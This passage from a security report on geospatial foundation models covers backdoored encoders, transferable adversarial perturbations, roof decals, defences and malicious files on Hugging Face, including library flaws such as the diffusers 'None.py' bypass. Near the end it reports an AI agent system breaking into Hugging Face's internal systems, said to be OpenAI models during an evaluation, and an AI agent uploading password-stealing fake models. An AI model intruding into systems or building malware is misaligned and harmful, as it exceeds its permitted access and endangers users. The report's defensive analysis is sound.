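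In a harder test, the attacker had only RESISC images and the user fine-tuned on UC Merced. Both datasets include the target class, parking lots. The flip rate was 87.5% for ResNet-50, but 48.9% for a version of OpenAI's CLIP encoder and 39.7% for DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. All three had clean accuracy between 89% and 92%. The CLIP result varied widely between runs. Jin and colleagues suggest that CLIP is more resistant because its features shift more during ordinary fine-tuning. The lower flip rates are probably the better guide for remote sensing, since the large encoders teams now download are more like CLIP and DINOv2 than ResNet-50. But a backdoor that works about 40% of the time could still be useful to an attacker who can alter many images.

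To find out why the backdoor survives, Jin and colleagues saved copies of the encoder at different stages of the tampering. Copies that had learned the ordinary task better also tended to keep the backdoor better after fine-tuning, with a correlation of 0.54. The researchers think the backdoor and the task come to rely on the same features, so a user who preserves the encoder's ability to do the task also preserves the backdoor. This fits what Jia and colleagues found with frozen encoders, though Jin and colleagues say they have not established the mechanism.

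Their backdoor fails when the user's images look too different from the attacker's. They built one with photographs of house numbers. The flip rate was 45% when users fine-tuned on similar photographs, but 0.04% when they fine-tuned on handwritten digits, even though the digits had the same ten classes and clean accuracy on them was 99.4%. An attacker therefore has to guess both the user's task and the general look of the user's images. A backdoor built with aerial photographs at 0.3 metres per pixel might well fail for somebody who fine-tunes on Sentinel-2 images at 10 metres, but these experiments did not test this.

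The backdoor also fades if the user happens to train on clean copies of the images that the attacker poisoned. In one test with 919 poisoned images, the attack's success rate was 99.7% when the user had clean copies of none of them, about 7% with three quarters of them, and zero with all of them. Results in between varied widely from run to run. This could matter in remote sensing, where many teams use the same few labelled datasets, and it could also mislead teams about whether an encoder is safe. Suppose an attacker builds a backdoor from UC Merced images, and a team tests the encoder by fine-tuning it on UC Merced. The team may erase the backdoor in its test copy, find nothing, and then fine-tune the original file, which still contains the backdoor, on its own images.

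Training fewer weights does not avoid the problem either. In a single run, again on house numbers, the user trained 2.5% of the parameters with low-rank adaptation, and the attack succeeded 55% of the time.

### How much the attacker has to control

The main obstacle for an attacker who poisons a dataset is the number of images they must poison. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on models that handle both images and text, reports results at a poisoning rate of about 1%. Text triggers worked more than 90% of the time on most tasks, but the success of pixel triggers varied much more. In attacks meant to make a model refuse to answer, a small patch in the image succeeded 0% of the time on one model and 5% on another, while a pattern blended into the whole image succeeded 97% and 64% of the time. The pixel results are the relevant ones for most satellite encoders, which take no text,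 and they suggest that poisoning 1% of the images is sometimes enough.

One percent of the labelled flood images that the Prithvi team used is only four or five images, while 1% of TerraMesh is 90,000 samples. But the large pretraining sets contain mostly unlabelled images, and none of the experiments described here involved poisoning unlabelled images to corrupt an encoder, so the figures for labelled sets may be a poor guide to the risk for pretraining sets.

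An attacker can alter an encoder without any of the user's data. Jin and colleagues gave the attacker as few as 3,000 images, 150 of them with the trigger, while the user fine-tuned on about 200 times as many. With 3,000 images, the attack succeeded 55% of the time, no less often than with 73,000. Tampering with a copy of a public encoder also takes very little computing compared with pretraining the encoder. Jin and colleagues' whole procedure ran for between 30 minutes and six hours on one graphics processor, and Yang and colleagues needed about 11.5 hours.

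The harder steps for this attacker are probably persuading a user to download the altered copy and getting the trigger into an image that the finished model will process.

### Whether the trigger reaches the model intact

An attacker who cannot access the image files has to put the trigger on the ground, which looks feasible for the white squares. Brewer's square would be 7.5 metres wide at UC Merced's resolution, and the one Yang and colleagues used on EuroSAT would be about 29 metres wide, roughly three Sentinel-2 pixels. A large roof or tarpaulin could be that size. In both experiments, however, the square sat in a fixed corner of the image, and an attacker does not control where the user's software will cut the scene into tiles.

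The trigger that survives full fine-tuning is a faint pattern over the whole image that changes each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. Probably nobody could reproduce it with objects on the ground. Jin and colleagues also tried simpler patterns, including random noise and regular waves, but fine-tuning largely erased their effect. No experiment described here tests a trigger that someone could build outdoors against a user who fine-tunes the whole encoder. An attacker seems to need access to the image files to target such a user. With that access, the attacker could also edit the image directly, for example to remove an airfield, although a faint pattern may be harder to notice.

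Sensor noise seems to give little protection. Jin and colleagues added random noise of increasing standard deviation to UC Merced images, presumably with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Noise strength | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 93.9% |
| 0.02 | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| 0.05 | 84.2% | 78.2% |
| 0.10 | 74.1% | 36.3% |
| 0.20 | 50.8% | 4.0% |

On that scale the trigger changes a pixel by at most about 0.03, so it still worked most of the time under noise stronger than itself. This is possible because random noise, unlike a fixed pattern, tends to cancel out over thousands of pixels. Noise strong enough to stop most attacks also ruined the model for ordinary use. The test did not cover other kinds of noise that real sensors produce, such as stripes in optical images and speckle in radar images.

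None of the studies cited here measures the effect of resampling, in which software converts an image to a different pixel size. Resampling to larger pixels averages neighbouring values, so it should blur a fine pattern and leave a coarse one mostly intact. An attacker could respond with a coarser trigger, but Dräger and colleagues found that coarser triggers can be harder for a model to learn. On UC Merced, the success rate of their blended trigger fell from 81% at the finest setting to 34% at a much coarser middle setting and 19% at the coarsest. On the larger AID dataset, it was above 96% at the middle setting and fell to 35% at the coarsest. Resampling would probably reduce an attacker's options without eliminating them.

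The same studies do not test atmospheric correction, which estimates and removes the effect of air and haze on the light. To a first approximation, the correction shifts and rescales the brightness of each band. A white square would probably remain a white square, and a faint pattern would gain or lose contrast along with everything around it. An attacker could also bypass the correction by altering images afterward, for example in an archive of finished products.

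Xu and colleagues describe triggers made of real objects as an open question in Earth observation, and mention changing light, distortion and shadows as difficulties. They describe a driving experiment in which a sticker on a stop sign made a backdoored model read it as a 100 km/h speed limit. The camera in that experiment was close to the sign, whereas a satellite is hundreds of kilometres away and the sun and clouds differ on each pass.

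### Multispectral foundation models

None of the studies cited here tampers with a multispectral geospatial foundation model such as Prithvi, TerraMind or OlmoEarth. Two come fairly close. Yang and colleagues used Sentinel-2 images, but with networks pretrained on everyday photographs. Dräger and colleagues used images with a near-infrared band for their mapping tests, but they poisoned the training data of conventional mapping networks rather than altering a pretrained encoder.

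The attack on encoders would probably carry over to satellite models. The argument about matching features assumes only that the encoder is frozen and that a user trains new layers on its features. It does not depend on the number of image bands or the pretraining method. Extra bands might help an attacker, since people usually look at three bands at a time and could miss a pattern in a fourth. Xu and colleagues suggest that attackers could use the spectral detail of remote sensing images to make triggers harder to see.

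Other differences could make the attack harder. Most of the encoder experiments give one label to a whole image, whereas Prithvi's flood model labels each pixel. In the tests by Dräger and colleagues, the white square had little effect on pixel labels. Prithvi can also take images from several dates, so an attacker might have to place the trigger in more than one of them. Users often fine-tune these models on a new region or sensor, and in the test with handwritten digits, a large change in the images' appearance defeated the backdoor.

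A user who freezes a geospatial encoder from an unknown source should assume that a backdoor in it could work. For a user who fine-tunes the whole encoder, the evidence from photographic models is worrying but inconclusive. A direct test would need fairly little computing power. Researchers could plant a backdoor in a copy of Prithvi, fine-tune it on Sen1Floods11 using a single graphics processor, as its makers did, and count how many flooded pixels it stops detecting when the trigger is present.

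## Can an attacker exploit a public model that nobody has altered?

An attacker can exploit an unaltered public model if they can change the images that the user's model will process. The attacker downloads the encoder that the user started from, computes a faint pattern that disrupts its features, and adds the pattern to the user's images. With one widely used encoder, this attack cut accuracy on aerial scenes from 94% to 14%. There is much less evidence that it works on models that users have fully fine-tuned, or with patterns printed and placed on the ground.

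### How the pattern carries over

The user's model computes *g*(*f*(*x*)), where *x* is the image and *f* is the public encoder, which anyone can download. The attacker does not know *g*, or even what task it performs. But if a small change δ makes *f*(*x* + δ) very different from *f*(*x*), then *g* receives features that no longer describe the image.

Bai and colleagues look for such a change by concentrating on a few neurons, which here are individual numbers in the encoder's list of features. A ResNet-50 encoder has 2,048 of them. For a neuron φ, they choose the δ that makes the average of

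(*t* − φ(*x* + δ))²

as small as possible over a set of photographs, where *t* is an extreme target value. They set *t* ten standard deviations above the neuron's usual average. No pixel may change by more than 16/255, so a brightness of 100 on the usual scale of 0 to 255 can end up anywhere between 84 and 116.

One neuron can be enough because a simple final layer scores each class by adding up the features with different weights. An extreme value in one feature greatly raises the score of whichever class gives that feature the most weight, which can outweigh everything else in the image. When the attack aimed only for a neuron's average value, a ResNet-50 classifier still labelled 86% of UC Merced images correctly. When the target was ten standard deviations from the average, accuracy fell to 5%, about the same as guessing among 21 classes.

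They computed δ on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, without any aerial images. The same δ works on many images, so an attacker can prepare it before seeing any of the user's images.

### How far accuracy fell

The table gives accuracy under the strongest version of the attack, which drives 12 neurons at once. All four encoders were pretrained on ImageNet, and Bai and colleagues retrained only the last layer (for ResNet) or the last three (for VGG) on aerial scenes.

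| Encoder | UC Merced: ordinary images | UC Merced: perturbed | AID: ordinary images | AID: perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 93.24% | 11.49% | 89.66% | 5.42% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.48% | 14.35% | 90.44% | 6.82% |
| VGG11 | 90.76% | 28.28% | 89.80% | 16.14% |
| VGG19 | 91.33% | 16.84% | 87.40% | 8.93% |

Choosing the 12 neurons for their statistical dependence on one another made little difference. ResNet-50 scored 14.4% on UC Merced with the chosen neurons and 16.4% with 12 random ones.

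They do not report how much random noise of the same strength would lower accuracy. But in Jin and colleagues' test on UC Merced, random noise of roughly this strength lowered accuracy by only about 5 percentage points, so noise would explain little of an 80-point fall.

An attacker who guesses the wrong encoder does less damage, though still a lot. The ResNet-50 classifier scored 39% on UC Merced when the attacker had used ResNet-18, and 61% or 64% with one of the VGG networks. Perturbations computed on ResNet-50 also worked on two lighter designs, lowering EfficientNet-B0 from 90% to 45% on UC Merced and MobileNet from 94% to 62%. On AID they fell further, to 23% and 40%. Attacks may transfer between the networks in the main test partly because those networks all learned from the same ImageNet photographs and so rely on similar cues.

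The set-up favoured the attacker in several ways. The users had frozen nearly all of the encoder, the networks date from the mid-2010s, and the images were three-colour aerial scenes with one label each. The attacker could also alter the pixels directly, which in practice means getting into an image archive or a data provider's system, or supplying the image. Supplying the image may be the easiest, since a farmer who sends drone photographs of damaged crops to an insurer controls those files completely.

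### Fine-tuned and newer models

Training a new final layer does not seem to make a vulnerable encoder more robust to attack. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) compared encoders on ImageNet and again with new final layers for other tasks, and the most vulnerable encoders were largely the same both times.

Full fine-tuning should help more, because it changes *f* itself and leaves the attacker with an outdated copy, but two studies of general image encoders suggest that it does not help enough. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) assumes the same kind of attacker, who has only the public encoder, and describes the attack's effect as persisting after fine-tuning. Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, report that the effects of earlier attacks also persist.

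The best remote sensing evidence on models trained for a mapping task is less alarming. Yu, Xu and Ghamisi (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection*, attacked six models that map what changed between two images of a place, and into what. They used four datasets, one from Landsat, and allowed each pixel to change by at most 2/255, an eighth of Bai's limit. They measured success as the percentage fall in a score that credits a changed pixel only if the model finds the change and names the land cover correctly.

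| Where the attacker computed the perturbation | Fall in the score |
|---|---|
| On the target model itself | 85% to 90% |
| On a model with the same type of encoder (PVTv2-B2) | 27% in one direction, 13% in the other |
| On any other model, on average | about 3% |
| Nowhere (random noise) | under 0.1% |

Transfer was several times stronger between the one pair of models that shared a type of encoder, as Bai's argument predicts. Yu and colleagues call this an association, since the models differ in other ways too. They also warn against treating the 3% as evidence of safety, because they did not try methods designed to improve transfer.

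In the same study, when the attacker had full access to the target model, maps of where change had occurred lost only 23% to 32% of their score. A corrupted map could therefore look plausible to someone checking it by eye, even with the wrong crops or buildings labeled. Altering just the earlier image still cut the score for the later date by 30% to 59%, depending on the model, so an attacker may need access to only one of the two images.

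Better methods improve transfer, at least against chat models that answer questions about satellite images. These models usually join a public image encoder, often OpenAI's CLIP, to a language model. In *GeoThreat*, another group (Fu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) computed perturbations on five public versions of CLIP at once, with the same 16/255 limit as Bai's team. They tried to make the chat models describe a scene the attacker chose, such as a car park instead of a residential area, and used a language model to judge whether the description matched that scene. They succeeded 71% to 75% of the time against GeoChat and TeoChat, two models built for remote sensing.

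The attack succeeded against GPT-5-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model whose weights are not public, 50% of the time with one set of images and 71% with another. The weakest of the earlier methods tested succeeded about 2% of the time on the same model. Withholding a model's weights therefore protects users only partly, since an attacker can work from similar public encoders. However, the attacker must run a new calculation of up to 300 steps for every image.

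None of these studies computes a perturbation on Prithvi, TerraMind or OlmoEarth and tests it on a user's model. *REOBench* (2025) describes itself as the first study of the robustness of remote sensing foundation models. As with backdoors, the basic argument should still apply to users who freeze one of these encoders. For users who fine-tune all the weights for a mapping task, the results of Yu and colleagues are probably a better guide than Bai's.

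### Patterns placed on the ground

An attacker who cannot alter the image files has to change the physical scene. A backdoor's trigger can be a plain white square, because the attacker has trained the model to respond to it. A pattern aimed at an unaltered model usually needs more detail, and the sensor has to be able to resolve that detail.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, designed two-metre decals for vehicle roofs to hide the vehicles from models that analyse overhead images. Each pixel in their simulated images covered 5.6 centimetres of ground, so a decal was about 36 pixels wide. A decal would have to be about 11 metres wide to span as many pixels in Maxar's sharpest satellite images, where each pixel covers about 30 centimetres. It would have to be about 360 metres wide for Sentinel-2 and more than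 a kilometre wide for Landsat. This kind of attack is therefore mainly a concern for people who use drone or aircraft images.

Shrestha and colleagues designed roof decals to make mapping and object-detection models fail, using only colours that they had measured their printer producing. In simulation, the best decals raised one mapping model's failure rate by about 12 percentage points compared with a control decal of the same size. Against object detectors, the increase was under 3 points, and most of the apparent success came from having any object of that size on the roof. When they printed the decals and photographed them from the air, they detected no effect. However, this physical test could only rule out success rates above 13.3%, so the decals may have worked about as well as the simulation predicted.

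Woo and Lee (2026) had more success in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, but they gave the attacker full knowledge of the finished detector, including the user's fine-tuning. A printed sheet about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on a car's roof cut the detector's confidence to between 20% and 34% of its normal level. Strips laid around the car worked best in digital tests, but the roof sheet worked better outdoors. Simulating weather while designing the patterns did not reliably help.

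Bai and colleagues are worried about an attacker who has only the public encoder, but none of the physical tests described here covers that case. Such an attack would lose some of its effect when transferred to the user's model and more when the pattern is printed.

*Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes an attack that replaces fine pixel-level noise with patterns that look like patches of fog. It argues that pixel-level noise transfers poorly between models and rarely survives image processing, while different models share a reliance on broader features that fog can disturb. However, the fog is computed and added to the image file, so this attacker also needs access to the pixels.

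### Defences and their costs

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the user trains the model on perturbed images with the correct labels. It works, but tends to make the model less accurate on ordinary images. Lei and colleagues cite one method for public encoders, Gen-AF, that raised accuracy on perturbed images from 35.6% to 62.3% but lowered it on ordinary images from 82.0% to 68.7%. That trade-off is a bad one for a team that maps crops from a space agency's archive, because nearly all its images will be ordinary, but it might be reasonable for an analyst looking for hidden military equipment.

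Lei and colleagues try to avoid this loss of accuracy by using three encoders. Two are public encoders that were trained in different ways and then adversarially fine-tuned. The user trains the third on ordinary local images. The combined model gives more weight to whichever encoders are more confident about an image. In tests with encoders pretrained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, average accuracy on ordinary images barely changed for two datasets and rose for four, probably partly because the third encoder had learned from the user's own data. But with one of the 11 pretraining methods, accuracy on CIFAR-10 itself fell by 3.8 points. The user also has to train an extra encoder and run all three on every image, which would take a lot of computation for a continental map.

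This defence assumes that differently trained encoders share few weaknesses. Fu and colleagues' results are evidence against that, because their attacks transferred better when they targeted several encoders together. But all five of their encoders were versions of CLIP, so they probably shared more weaknesses than encoders trained in quite different ways would.

A less demanding defence alters the image instead of the model. *Dithering Defense* (2026) describes reducing each image to a few brightness levels before it reaches the encoder and spreading the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels. In its example, three levels stopped the attack, two destroyed the picture's content, and 20 let the perturbation through. Three levels may be too few for a model that tells crops apart by small differences in brightness.

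How well a defence works also depends on what the attacker knows about it. *ARMOR* (2026), a paper on car detection in aerial images, distinguishes attackers who are unaware of the defence from those who have the defended model's weights and design their pattern against it. Testing a defence only against unaware attackers may overstate how well it works.

### When two maps share an encoder

One perturbation can damage every model built on the same encoder, so a second model that shares it is a poor check on the first. Ordinary mistakes can coincide too. In the earlier example of two flood maps that each miss 10% of flooded pixels, both miss 1% if the misses are independent and up to 10% if they coincide. Most real pairs will fall somewhere between. If the correlation between the misses is *r*, the share that both maps miss is

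0.01 + 0.09 × *r*

A correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5%, more than five times the share for independent maps.

Researchers call this reliance on the same system algorithmic monoculture. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each organisation using it and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would. In their analysis, the harm arises because the organisations' failures coincide. Experiments only partly support extending this result to shared encoders. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), sharing training data reliably made different systems fail the same people, but sharing a foundation model had mixed effects that depended heavily on how users adapted it.

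The most direct measurements come from medical images. In *Different Models, Shared Failures*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) froze 11 public encoders and trained small final layers on them to outline things like polyps and brain tumours. They scored each model on each test image and checked whether the models did badly on the same images. Across five tasks, the average correlation between two models was 0.87 to 0.96 if they shared an encoder or used encoders from the same release, and 0.23 to 0.68 otherwise. Some images are harder for every model, but adjusting for difficulty did not remove the gap.

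These figures probably overstate the problem for two separate agencies. Most of the models that shared an encoder also shared training images and a final-layer design, and differed only in the random numbers used to start training. Models that agencies trained with their own labels and decoders would be more likely to make different mistakes.

Using different encoders had limited benefit because the models still tended to fail together. Choi and colleagues counted a score in roughly the bottom third as a failure. They calculated that a group of four models was equivalent to 4 / (1 + 3*r*) independent models, where *r* is the average correlation between failures. Groups with four different encoders were equivalent to between 1.6 and 2.9 independent models, depending on the task.

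Fine-tuning the encoders did not reliably help either. On one task, outlining part of the optic nerve, the correlation between models that shared an encoder or release stayed at 0.87, while the correlation between models that shared neither rose from 0.31 to 0.66. It may have risen because all the models trained on the same images.

There is evidence on how much satellite models' features differ, but not on how often their maps fail together. *Towards Consistent Geospatial Representations* (2026) compares five geospatial foundation models and reports average similarity scores from 0.26 for the least similar pair to 0.83 for TerraMind and CROMA. Similarity poorly predicted which models would complement each other. On Sen1Floods11, the models in a pair scoring 0.36 complemented each other about as much as those in a pair scoring 0.70. *Better Together* (2026) reports that combining embeddings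 from different models improved results on four of six tasks, so the models do not all contain the same information. Two flood agencies could measure how often their models fail together by running both on the same labelled floods and counting the pixels that both miss.

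## How often are public model files and hosts compromised?

Security researchers have found few malicious files among the millions of public models. Their counts range from one repository in several hundred thousand to one in a few thousand, because the researchers looked for different things. The counts cover all of Hugging Face, not just remote sensing models. Even one malicious file can do a lot of harm, since loading it may run an attacker's program on the user's computer with the user's own permissions. That program could steal the password to an image archive and give the attacker access to the user's image files, which most of the attacks on encoders described so far require.

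### How loading a model can run code

Many PyTorch models come as pickle files. Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and a pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding them. An instruction can call almost any Python function, including one that runs a system command. Python follows the instructions while loading the file, so an attacker's command can run before the user has any weights to test. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, cite earlier cases in which such files stole credentials or opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker run commands on the victim's machine.

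Since version 2.6, PyTorch has by default blocked unexpected instructions when it loads a pickle file. Teams that use older versions, or scripts that turn the setting off, don't have this protection.

Hugging Face also scans uploads, but heise online's *Hugging Face* describes two malicious models that the site's scanners did not flag. One scanner, Picklescan, apparently did not recognise the file as a pickle. Picklescan works from a list of dangerous functions. ReversingLabs, the security company that found the two models, notes that researchers at another company had already found functions that can run code but were missing from the list. Picklescan also had trouble with damaged pickle files, which can still be dangerous because Python can run the instructions that come before the damaged part.

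Some models need code as well as weights. A researcher who invents a layer that the standard libraries cannot build uploads Python files to build it. Hugging Face's libraries are meant to run those files only if the user sets an option called `trust_remote_code`, which lets the uploader's code do anything the user could do on that machine. Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories (1.74%), and about 64% of those were for generating text. On PyTorch Hub, a much smaller site, all 26 repositories relied on custom code.

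Siddiq and colleagues then ran several code checkers on these repositories. One flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but 78% of its findings were a minor style issue, so this is better evidence of careless programming than of attacks. They also tried the kinds of scanner that Hugging Face uses on uploads, which mainly inspect saved model files. These scanners found nothing in the code that runs when a model is loaded, so a clean result from a pickle scanner is weak evidence that the Python files stored with the weights are safe.

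Datasets can contain code too. A dataset's repository may include a script that fetches and arranges the data, and running it executes any code the author put there. A team that refuses to run programs from strangers might overlook this risk when downloading labelled flood images.

### Flaws in the libraries

A user who refuses to run repository code still depends on the library to enforce that refusal. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) describes flaws in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models, that let a repository run code without permission. The library checked for custom code before loading it, but the two steps used different rules. If the user had not named any custom code, the loading step turned Python's empty value, `None`, into a file name and looked for `None.py`, which the check ignored. An attacker could put a program in that file and still provide a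 working model, so the user would see nothing unusual.

Another flaw involved timing. The library requested the model's configuration file from Hugging Face, checked it, and then contacted the site again for everything else. An attacker who changed the repository between the two requests could insert code after the check. The gap was about 0.3 seconds, so the attack would fail against nearly every individual user. But someone who controlled a popular repository could repeatedly make and undo the change until it fell between a user's two requests.

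Zaban and Shani reported both flaws in March 2026, and Hugging Face released a corrected version, 0.38.0, six weeks later. They also reported a similar timing flaw in transformers, a more widely used library that loads language models and many image encoders. After a user approves a repository's code, the library may fetch a newer version, print a warning and run the new code anyway. Users can avoid this by specifying the exact version of the repository to download.

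Remote sensing software has also had a serious flaw. TorchGeo, one of the four packages on which IBM built TerraTorch, has a function that takes the name of a set of weights and returns the matching entry. In versions 0.4 to 0.6.0, that part of TorchGeo used Python's `eval` command, which runs text as code, according to GitLab's *CVE-2024-49048* (2026). If a public mapping website passed a visitor's text to the function, the visitor could send a command instead of a name, without uploading a model. TorchGeo's developers fixed the flaw in version 0.6.1. The risk was much lower for teams that used TorchGeo only on their own computers, because outsiders could not supply the text. GCVE's *CVE-2024-49048* (2024) shows that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw in November 2024.

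### What safetensors prevents

Safetensors is a file format that stores weights and no instructions. A short header lists the name, shape and position of each array of numbers, and the numbers follow. Loading the file copies those numbers into memory, so there is nothing to execute. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, adds that the loader rejects any file unless the listed arrays fill it exactly. An attacker therefore can't attach a program to the end.

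This protection covers only the weights file. Python code stored alongside a safetensors file can still run if the user allows it. Attackers can also hide data in the weights. Düzgün cites EvilModel, a 2021 demonstration that wrote malware into the least significant bits of a model's weights, which barely changed their values. Malware stored this way does nothing until another program extracts it, so it is a smaller worry than a malicious pickle.

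Safetensors does not protect against backdoors, because a backdoored encoder consists of ordinary numbers that save and load without any warning. Converting a suspicious pickle file to safetensors can also be unsafe, because the user has to load the pickle first. Loading it can run the attacker's code unless the user does so with PyTorch's restricted setting or on an isolated machine.

The list of files in a repository usually shows whether loading the model could run the uploader's code. A `.safetensors` weights file contains no code. Files ending in `.pt`, `.pth`, `.ckpt` or `.bin` are usually PyTorch files that use pickle, a format that can contain code. Python files next to the weights, or an `auto_map` entry in the configuration file, suggest that loading the model requires code from the repository. Libraries such as TerraTorch and timm already include the code for many encoders, so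 users who load those encoders through the library need only the weights. They must trust the library's maintainers, but can avoid running code from a different uploader for every model.

### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that an intruder had broken into part of its internal systems (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The intruder got in by uploading a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the software that automatically processes uploaded datasets. One was a loader that ran code supplied with the dataset. The other allowed text in a dataset's configuration file to run as code.

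This gave the intruder control of a program on one processing machine, then of the machine itself. From there, the intruder collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud services and moved into several internal groups of computers over a weekend. An autonomous AI agent system carried out these steps. Hugging Face's investigators recovered a log of more than 17,000 events. Zaban and Shani report that OpenAI later said its own models had carried out the intrusion during an evaluation.

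Hugging Face confirmed that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several service credentials. It found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and it verified that its published software was clean. It had not yet determined whether the intruder had seen customers' data. According to the security company Elastic, Hugging Face later reported that the only customer content involved was a set of solutions to cybersecurity exercises, held in five datasets.

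On this evidence, somebody who downloaded Prithvi or OlmoEarth that month probably got the genuine file. The assurance comes from the company the intruder broke into, but others can check it. A publisher that kept its original files can compare them with the hosted copies, and a user who recorded a file's cryptographic hash before July can compare it with the hosted copy's hash.

The intrusion also shows that attackers can use dataset code to break into even a company whose business is hosting such files. Hugging Face has closed the two routes the intruder used. A university laboratory that runs dataset scripts on its own server may have the same weakness and is less likely to notice an attack.

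### Why one host matters

Hugging Face hosts all five of the geospatial model families compared at the start. An intruder who could change public files there could replace the weights of all five. A flood-mapping team that planned to switch to another public encoder might find that one altered or unavailable too.

A model file on another website may not be an independent copy. OpenCSG, a platform that Siddiq and colleagues also studied, added a feature in 2024 for copying repositories from elsewhere in bulk. The number of new repositories with custom code then jumped to 3,863 in one month. Such a copy would be a useful backup only if it was made before an attack, since a later one would include the altered file.

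Concentrating models on a large host has some advantages. The host can pay for scanners, investigators and staff who remove malicious files within hours, which a university running its own download page probably can't. If remote sensing groups all moved to their own small servers, a single intrusion would affect fewer models, but intrusions would probably be more frequent and take longer to notice. Keeping a local copy of the files is a cheaper precaution. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that after the July intrusion, Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig advised teams to back up model weights as rigorously as databases. A local copy would also let a flood agency keep working if the site went offline during a storm.

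### How many malicious models researchers have found

In a scan for the security site Malspark on 26 November 2026, Düzgün checked all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones. People had downloaded them 2,428 times in total, though one person can account for several downloads.

All five were language models in GGUF, a format for running models on personal computers. One attacker had added a Windows program to the end of two of the files, in a section that the software running the model does not read. The program gives the attacker remote control of the computer. On the day of the scan, the attacker also changed each model's chat template, a short piece of code that arranges the text of a conversation before the model processes it. With the new templates, the models' replies included a request to run a command that would unpack and start the hidden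 program. Anyone who had checked the templates when the models first appeared would probably have found nothing wrong, so a check covers only the version of the repository that the user examined.

Other counts are much higher. In its *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026), the security company JFrog reports identifying 495 models on Hugging Face that contained working malicious code, such as reverse shells and programs for stealing passwords. Protect AI, which scans models in partnership with Hugging Face, has flagged about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, according to The Next Web (2026). The table compares these figures with the count of custom code.

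| Source | What they counted | Number | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Düzgün | Malicious models online on one day | 5 | 3,273,389 repositories | 1 in 655,000 |
| JFrog | Models with working malicious code | 495 | 1.4 million models published in 2025 | 1 in 2,800 |
| Protect AI, in The Next Web | Models with an unsafe or suspicious issue | 51,700 | More than 4 million models | At most 1 in 77 |
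| Siddiq and colleagues | Repositories with custom code | 36,697 | 2,107,935 repositories | 1 in 57 |

The bottom two rows mostly measure opportunities for attack, since custom code is usually harmless and "suspicious" is a much weaker finding than "malicious". Düzgün's rate is probably too low for malware in general, because the scan seems to have focused on tricks specific to language-model files and could count only what Hugging Face had not yet removed. JFrog's figure looks like the best available estimate, though it is rough. Some of the 495 models may date from before 2025, which would make the true rate for that year's uploads lower. JFrog also sells tools for detecting malicious software, so it has an incentive to report a lot of it.

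At JFrog's rate, a team that downloaded 20 repositories at random would have about a 0.7% chance of getting at least one malicious model. Few teams choose at random, though. Downloading Prithvi from IBM and NASA's own page should carry a lower risk, and picking an unfamiliar copy from a search page may carry a higher one.

### Imitations and stolen accounts

Popularity is poor evidence that a file is genuine. In May 2026, somebody uploaded a fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model under a similar name. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the uploader copied the original's description almost word for word and added a program that installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the fake reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads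 and 667 likes in 18 hours, but that the attackers may have inflated those numbers. Investigators then found six more repositories with a similar program.

Someone could easily do the same with a satellite model. Nothing suggests that the unofficial *PrithviFlood* page is malicious, but a user in a hurry could mistake it for the original.

AI agents may be making such fakes easier to produce. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), which summarises a JFrog investigation, an agent uploaded a fake version of the Llama language model on 24 November 2026. The fake's files contained a program for stealing passwords and access keys. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's keys. Five hours later, the same account uploaded a second fake, which contained code but no weights,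 and Hugging Face's scanners did not flag it.

Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of any victim other than the agent. PyTorch's newer default setting would have blocked the malicious pickle files in the first fake, but not the repository code in either fake. The program sent the stolen data to another Hugging Face repository, so a firewall that allowed ordinary uploads to Hugging Face would probably have let it through.

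Checking the account name does not help if an attacker has taken over a genuine account. Publishers' software logs in to Hugging Face with access tokens, which work much like passwords, and people sometimes leave tokens in software they release. JFrog searched public software and found 524 Hugging Face tokens, of which 454 (87%) still worked, compared with 18.5% for exposed tokens of all kinds. Some of the Hugging Face tokens may allow only reading, but an attacker with one that allowed writing could replace the weights on a publisher's official page, and every user who downloaded the latest version would get the altered file.

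### What malware counts say about remote sensing models

These counts do not measure how many public encoders contain backdoors. Malware scanners check files for instructions, hidden programs and known patterns of malicious code, and a backdoored encoder may contain none of these. Malware can also come with a model that works well, as the diffusers flaw shows, so a file may be unsafe to load even if its model produces accurate maps.

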